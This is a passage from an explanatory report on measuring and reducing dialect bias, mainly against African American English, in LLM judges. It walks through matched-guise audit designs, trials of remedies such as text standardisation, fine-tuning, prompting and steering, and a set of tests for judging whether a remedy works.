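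She also argues that *discrimination* is a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as *cruel* does. Measuring a difference in treatment can't by itself show that the treatment was discriminatory. That also requires an account of what the racial categories mean and a moral theory of fair treatment.

The usual reply is that researchers don't need to change anyone's race, only what the decision-maker perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, express this idea as a formula, which in words is:

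Effect of perceived race = average of [ Y(perceived as Black, other features) − Y(perceived as white, other features) ]

Here Y is the decision, such as whether a prosecutor files charges, and the other features of the person and case stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that perceiving someone's race often includes forming beliefs about those other features. A prosecutor who takes a defendant to be Black may, as part of the same perception, assume that the defendant is poor. Researchers who hold perceived wealth constant are choosing to exclude this assumption from the effect they measure. That choice depends on a theory of how people perceive race and a view of what fair treatment requires, and researchers seldom defend either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend both, but they don't reject experiments.

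A matched-guise experiment avoids part of the difficulty because the auditor changes the wording and doesn't have to imagine the same tenant with a different race. Whatever race is, the experiment can show that an AAE message received a lower rating than an SAE message with the same facts. But the auditor faces the difficulty again when calling the result racial discrimination.

Suppose a landlord's LLM judge rates tenants 0.5 points lower when they write in African American English, but the gap shrinks to 0.2 points when both versions state the same income. One auditor might conclude that most of the original gap was a reaction to presumed income rather than race. Another might answer that assuming a Black tenant is poor is what makes the treatment discriminatory. More data wouldn't settle this disagreement. The auditor should report both gaps and explain which one matters for the decision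 and why.

The reply about perception also assumes that the rater perceives the group. When Priest had the GPT system label the writers, it labeled 96% of the versions "young" and 92% "college", although half were meant to sound old and half to sound less educated. The remedies still varied with the style. A model's answers may not reveal every association that affects its decisions, but it is still safer to call these gaps effects of style than effects of perceived age or education.

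### What each design can support

The table sets out three increasingly ambitious claims that an auditor might make about the landlord's judge.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The AAE wording lowers the rating | Matched pairs with the same facts, and a paraphrase control |
| The language that AAE speakers typically use lowers the rating | Many writers and topics, with dialect features as common as in real messages, and a comparison with unmatched texts |
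| The judge discriminates against Black tenants | Real decisions, evidence that the penalty is tied to the group, and an argument that language should not count |

A caricature of AAE can support the claim that the judge reacts to wording, but it can't show what typical AAE speakers experience. Even with realistic texts, the penalty for a message isn't the average penalty for the group, because people in the group write in different ways. If AAE lowers a message's rating by 0.5 points and 30% of the landlord's Black tenants write in recognisable AAE, dialect lowers the average rating of Black tenants by 0.15 points. White tenants who use some of the same features may also get lower ratings.

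An auditor can test whether a penalty is tied to the group by comparing AAE with language that departs from SAE just as much but has different associations. The Georgia essay raters were far more forgiving of learners' errors than of AAE features, which is evidence of such a tie. A reverse experiment that changed only the writer's apparent race would add to this evidence. But a judge that penalised all nonstandard grammar equally could still leave Black tenants worse off. Whether that is discrimination depends partly on whether a landlord has any good reason to care about the grammar of a message about late rent.

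## What reduces the gap

An auditor who considers a gap unfair can test a remedy by running a matched-guise experiment with the same pairs before and after applying it. Researchers have rarely done this with human raters. Annotators gave lower ratings of offence when told the dialect, and the gap between names was smaller among teachers who used a clear rubric, but neither experiment compared two dialects. The trials on language models are more complete.

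### Rewriting everything in one style

Priest tried to remove differences in style before the judge saw the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 36 guises of 500 of the held-out complaints in plain, polite English, with the events in order. Its instructions were to keep every fact and claim, including how certain the writer was. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then judged the standardised versions. The table gives the gaps on the scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (money).

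| Judge and gap | As written | One standard style | Average of three styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, college minus high school | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o-mini, high minus low socioeconomic status | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, old minus young | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Jev, college minus high school | 0.008 | −0.007 | within 0.001 of zero |
| Jev, old minus young | 0.015 | −0.012 | within 0.001 of zero |

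A single standard style reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its socioeconomic gap by 87%. These are point estimates, and the 95% interval for the remaining socioeconomic gap reaches 0.014, more than half the original gap. The socioeconomic gap in the rate of monetary remedies fell less, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points.

The judges still responded to the facts after standardisation. The difference in outcome between complaints with a documented bank error and complaints where the writer was at fault was 99% of its original size for GPT-4o-mini and 102% for Jev. Standardisation probably changed some facts, since at least one of the two LLM auditors flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardised texts.

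Jev's results show that standardising the texts does not always close a gap. Its age and education gaps reversed, so that the younger and less educated styles received slightly more generous remedies. This advantage was nearly as large as their earlier disadvantage. Before standardisation, the guise explained 55% of the variation in grammar between versions of a complaint and 72% of the variation in vocabulary. Afterwards it explained 4% and 32%. The remaining differences in vocabulary could explain how a gap survived, but not why it reversed.

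GPT-4o-mini had judged the original versions two days before the standardised ones, and an online model can change without notice. Priest therefore had it judge both sets again on a single day for 100 of the complaints. The education gap fell by 0.004 and the socioeconomic gap by 0.026, but both intervals included zero. The earlier decisions on these complaints were just as inconclusive, and 97% of the repeated decisions matched them, so the likely problem is too few complaints rather than a change in the model. Jev's reversals appeared again in the rerun.

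Standardisation also removes information that someone may need. The rewritten complaints were less emotional, and distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable. Priest recommends giving the standardised text only to the automated judge and keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

The trial did not include dialects, which add another difficulty because the rewriting model has to understand them. If it got *fitna* wrong, as the police transcript did, the judge could not recover the meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also objects that translating AAE into SAE erases the dialect and leaves the bias against it in place. This objection is strongest where people will read the result as the writer's own words. A tenant whose message is translated in a hidden step may care more about a fair decision than about preserving the dialect.

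### Steadier scores, unsteady decisions

Rewriting complaints in one standard style did not make individual outcomes more stable. The average difference between two versions of the same complaint went from 0.147 to 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini, a change that could be due to chance, and from 0.084 to 0.085 for Jev. Each rewrite is a new paraphrase, so two guises of a complaint still reach the judge in slightly different words.

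Priest also had every version rewritten in three styles (plain, formal and simple), collected a judgment on each and averaged the three judgments. This lowered the average difference between versions by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev. But when a majority of the three judgments decided whether to award money, disagreement between versions fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev.

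Averaging several judgments of each guise can narrow the gap in scores without making the decisions agree more often, because an average can fall between the two possible decisions. Suppose a complaint is such a close call that every rewrite has an even chance of winning money, whatever the guise. If money counts as 1 and no money as 0, single judgments of two guises differ by 0.50 on average, and averages of three judgments differ by about 0.31. A majority vote for each guise still has an even chance of awarding money, so the two guises receive different decisions half the time, as they do with single judgments.

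The scores may be steadier simply because each is an average of three judgments, which varies less than a single judgment even when the rewrites share one style. Priest did not test three rewrites in the same style. The method also triples the cost.

### Training a model to score both guises alike

Kondapally and colleagues changed the judge instead of the text. They recorded the ratings Llama 3.1 8B gave each SAE tweet shown alone, then trained the model to give those same ratings to both the SAE tweet and its AAE version. They call this counterfactual fairness fine-tuning. They held out 173 pairs for testing.

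The results were mixed, and the paper's accounts of the single-tweet test conflict. In the detailed results, the gap narrowed for laziness, unsophistication and incoherence, but widened for intelligence, determination, articulation, sophistication, aggression and rudeness. The introduction, however, lists intelligence, articulation and sophistication among the traits that improved. The sign of *d* may have caused the confusion. When a model favours SAE, *d* is positive for intelligence and negative for laziness, so a rise in *d* means a wider gap for intelligence but a narrower one for laziness. Because of the conflict, readers can't tell whether the training helped on intelligence, the trait closest to what a grader judges.

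In the side-by-side test, the reported gaps narrowed for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression and widened for the other eight traits, though most changes were small. The training had used only ratings of single tweets, and what the model learned evidently did not carry over well to comparisons. An employer who ranks applicants against each other could not rely on this training to narrow the gaps.

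Two features of the measurement make even these results hard to interpret. First, Llama refused to rate about 40% of single tweets before training but only 5.5% of AAE tweets and 2.9% of SAE tweets afterwards. The before and after results therefore cover different tweets, and the ones it had refused may be unusually offensive. Comparing only the pairs it rated both times would solve this. Second, a paired *d* can rise while the penalty falls. If training cut the average gap from 0.4 to 0.2 points and the standard deviation of the differences from 0.8 to 0.2, *d* would double from 0.5 to 1.0. The gap in points would be a better measure of success.

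### Why use the SAE score?

Training a model to give both guises the same score requires choosing a target score. Kondapally and colleagues chose the SAE rating because the untrained model rated SAE tweets less negatively. They stress that they don't regard SAE as the norm, but acknowledge that their method treats it as the reference point.

Training a grader to match its SAE score makes sense if it takes a point off AAE essays. This restores the lost point, whereas training both versions towards their average would take half a point from SAE writers. But the SAE score may be wrong too. If the model overrates fluent but empty essays in SAE, the training will teach it to overrate them in AAE as well.

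The targets in this trial were also unreliable. Llama gave the same rating in all five runs for at most 27% of tweets on any trait, and when the ratings vary, the most common of the five is a rough estimate of the model's usual rating.

Equal scores may not be the right target for every trait, because some of the SAE translations are more formal than the original tweets. A model trained to rate "the hubby" and "my husband" as equally sophisticated learns to ignore differences in formality as well as dialect. Pairs that differ only in dialect would avoid this. For tasks with a correct answer, a safer target is a score from graders who know both dialects, have a clear rubric, and pass a matched-guise audit themselves.

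### Instructions and steering

Adding an instruction takes far fewer resources than training. Kondapally and colleagues told Llama that the same meaning can be expressed in different dialects and that dialect should not influence its evaluation. In their main account, this reduced the gaps in side-by-side comparisons, and for several traits when tweets were judged singly, sometimes by more than fine-tuning did. Elsewhere they call the changes relatively small and mixed, and note that the side-by-side gaps often persisted. They consider prompting less reliable because its effect depends on the exact wording and varies between runs. The essay graders that Jadhav and colleagues tested had also been told to ignore style, but still took marks off for it.

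The same kind of prompt can narrow the gap between dialects in one model and widen it in another. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) used an LLM to score the bias in other models' responses from 1 to 10, then compared the scores for responses to AAE and SAE. Assigning a role to Claude Haiku reduced the difference from 2.03 to 0.67 points, but assigning one to Llama 3.2 increased it from 1.19 to 1.47. Asking Llama 3.2 to reason step by step increased it to 1.95. The LLM that assigned the scores may itself be influenced by dialect, so human checks would make the comparison more convincing.

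Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* computed the average difference between a model's internal activity after AAE text and after SAE text. Adding this difference to four layers as the model ran made the model more likely to continue AAE text in AAE. On 2,000 held-out pairs, the improvement was about twice that of the best alternative, and the alternatives included prompting and fine-tuning. But the experiment measured the model's choice of dialect, and a model that writes AAE more readily may still give AAE essays lower marks.

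### Feedback training

Hofmann and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback had more favourable associations with Black people when they were mentioned explicitly, but not with African American English. The finished models they compared could have differed in other ways, so Barnhart and colleagues trained their own models and applied matched guise probing before and after training.

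Llama 3 8B still linked the most extreme traits, good and bad, to African American English after training on a public dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. This was true for all three training methods tested. Training for longer and using two other preference datasets did not remove the pattern either. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern and largely kept it.

The size of the changes helps to explain this. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, the association scores in the matched tweets rose by 0.175 on average. A typical trait therefore became about 19% more likely after AAE, relative to SAE. But the standard deviation of the changes was only 0.031, so nearly all the traits rose by similar amounts and kept their positions relative to each other.

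Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions before feedback training. When Barnhart and colleagues did this, the average change shrank to 0.053, and they concluded that instruction training "calcifies" the model's biases. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate about 75,000 of the preference examples into AAE. Training on these shifted both traits and jobs towards AAE, again without changing the overall pattern.

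The trial covered two small models, and the researchers trained only a limited set of added weights. The preferences concerned whether answers were helpful or harmful, so few of them could have depended on what a model infers from a phrase such as "she be working". Feedback that directly rewarded equal treatment of two guises might do better. But it could do worse if the annotators or the reward model favored SAE.

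### General methods for LLM judges

The many methods for making LLM judges less biased usually target a preference for longer answers, for the first answer shown or for answers from the judge's own model family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that corrects a judge's confidence after it has compared two answers. If a judge is 80% confident in the longer answer in cases where people prefer it only 60% of the time, CaLLM lowers the judge's confidence in those cases. It looks for this kind of error in many groups of cases at once, including groups that nobody has named.

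Across five collections of human preferences, CaLLM typically reduced the errors linked to position, length and model family by 46% to 64%, and raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The researchers did not test it on dialect, accent or non-native phrasing, where it may not work because it treats human preferences as correct. If people chose the SAE answer in 70% of pairs that differ only in dialect, and a judge chose it in half of them, CaLLM would treat the judge's rate as an error and move it towards 70%, creating the gap an auditor wants to remove.

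Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies on five judges. Its style tests compared only formatted text with plain prose, and the paper lists formal and casual register among the things it did not measure. A prompt with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, run with the answers in both orders, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human raters from 58.0% to 69.5%. But the judge's preference for formatted answers rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means it always chooses them. So a remedy can make a judge agree with people more often without reducing its response to style.

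### Tests for a remedy

The auditor can apply five tests before adopting a remedy. The table shows them for the judge that rates tenants' messages from 1 to 5.

| Test | What to measure before and after | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap | Average SAE rating minus average AAE rating, on the same pairs | The interval for the reduction includes zero |
| Sensitivity to facts | Difference between a firm promise to pay and a refusal, in each dialect | The difference shrinks noticeably |
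| No reversal | The remaining gap, with its sign | The interval extends beyond the agreed bound in either direction |
| No added instability | Disagreement between repeated runs and between paraphrases in one dialect | Disagreement rises |
| New guises | All of the above, on pairs that played no part in building the remedy | The improvement disappears |

The first test needs an interval for the reduction itself, because a gap can lose significance after the remedy while hardly changing, for example by falling from 0.20 to 0.18 points. In Priest's trial, GPT-4o-mini's age gap halved, but the interval for the reduction ran from −0.008 to 0.023, so the remedy may have had no effect on it.

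The second test detects judges whose bias falls because they no longer distinguish well between the responses they score. Suppose a remedy reduces the dialect gap by 90%, from 0.5 to 0.05 points, but also reduces the difference between the promise and the refusal by 80%, from 2.0 to 0.4. The judge is then much less able to tell the tenants apart.

New guises should differ from the old ones in more than their wording. Kondapally and colleagues tested their model on unseen tweets, but these came from the same collection as the training tweets and were translated in the same way. In Priest's trial, GPT-4o-mini wrote the guises, standardised them and judged the results, so its own imitations may have been unusually easy for it to undo. A harder test would use messages by other writers, with dialect features that the remedy's designers did not include. If the judge ever ranks tenants, the test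 would present the messages both singly and side by side.

The tests also have to use the judge that will make the decisions, because the same rewriting that nearly removed two of GPT-4o-mini's gaps reversed two of Jev's.
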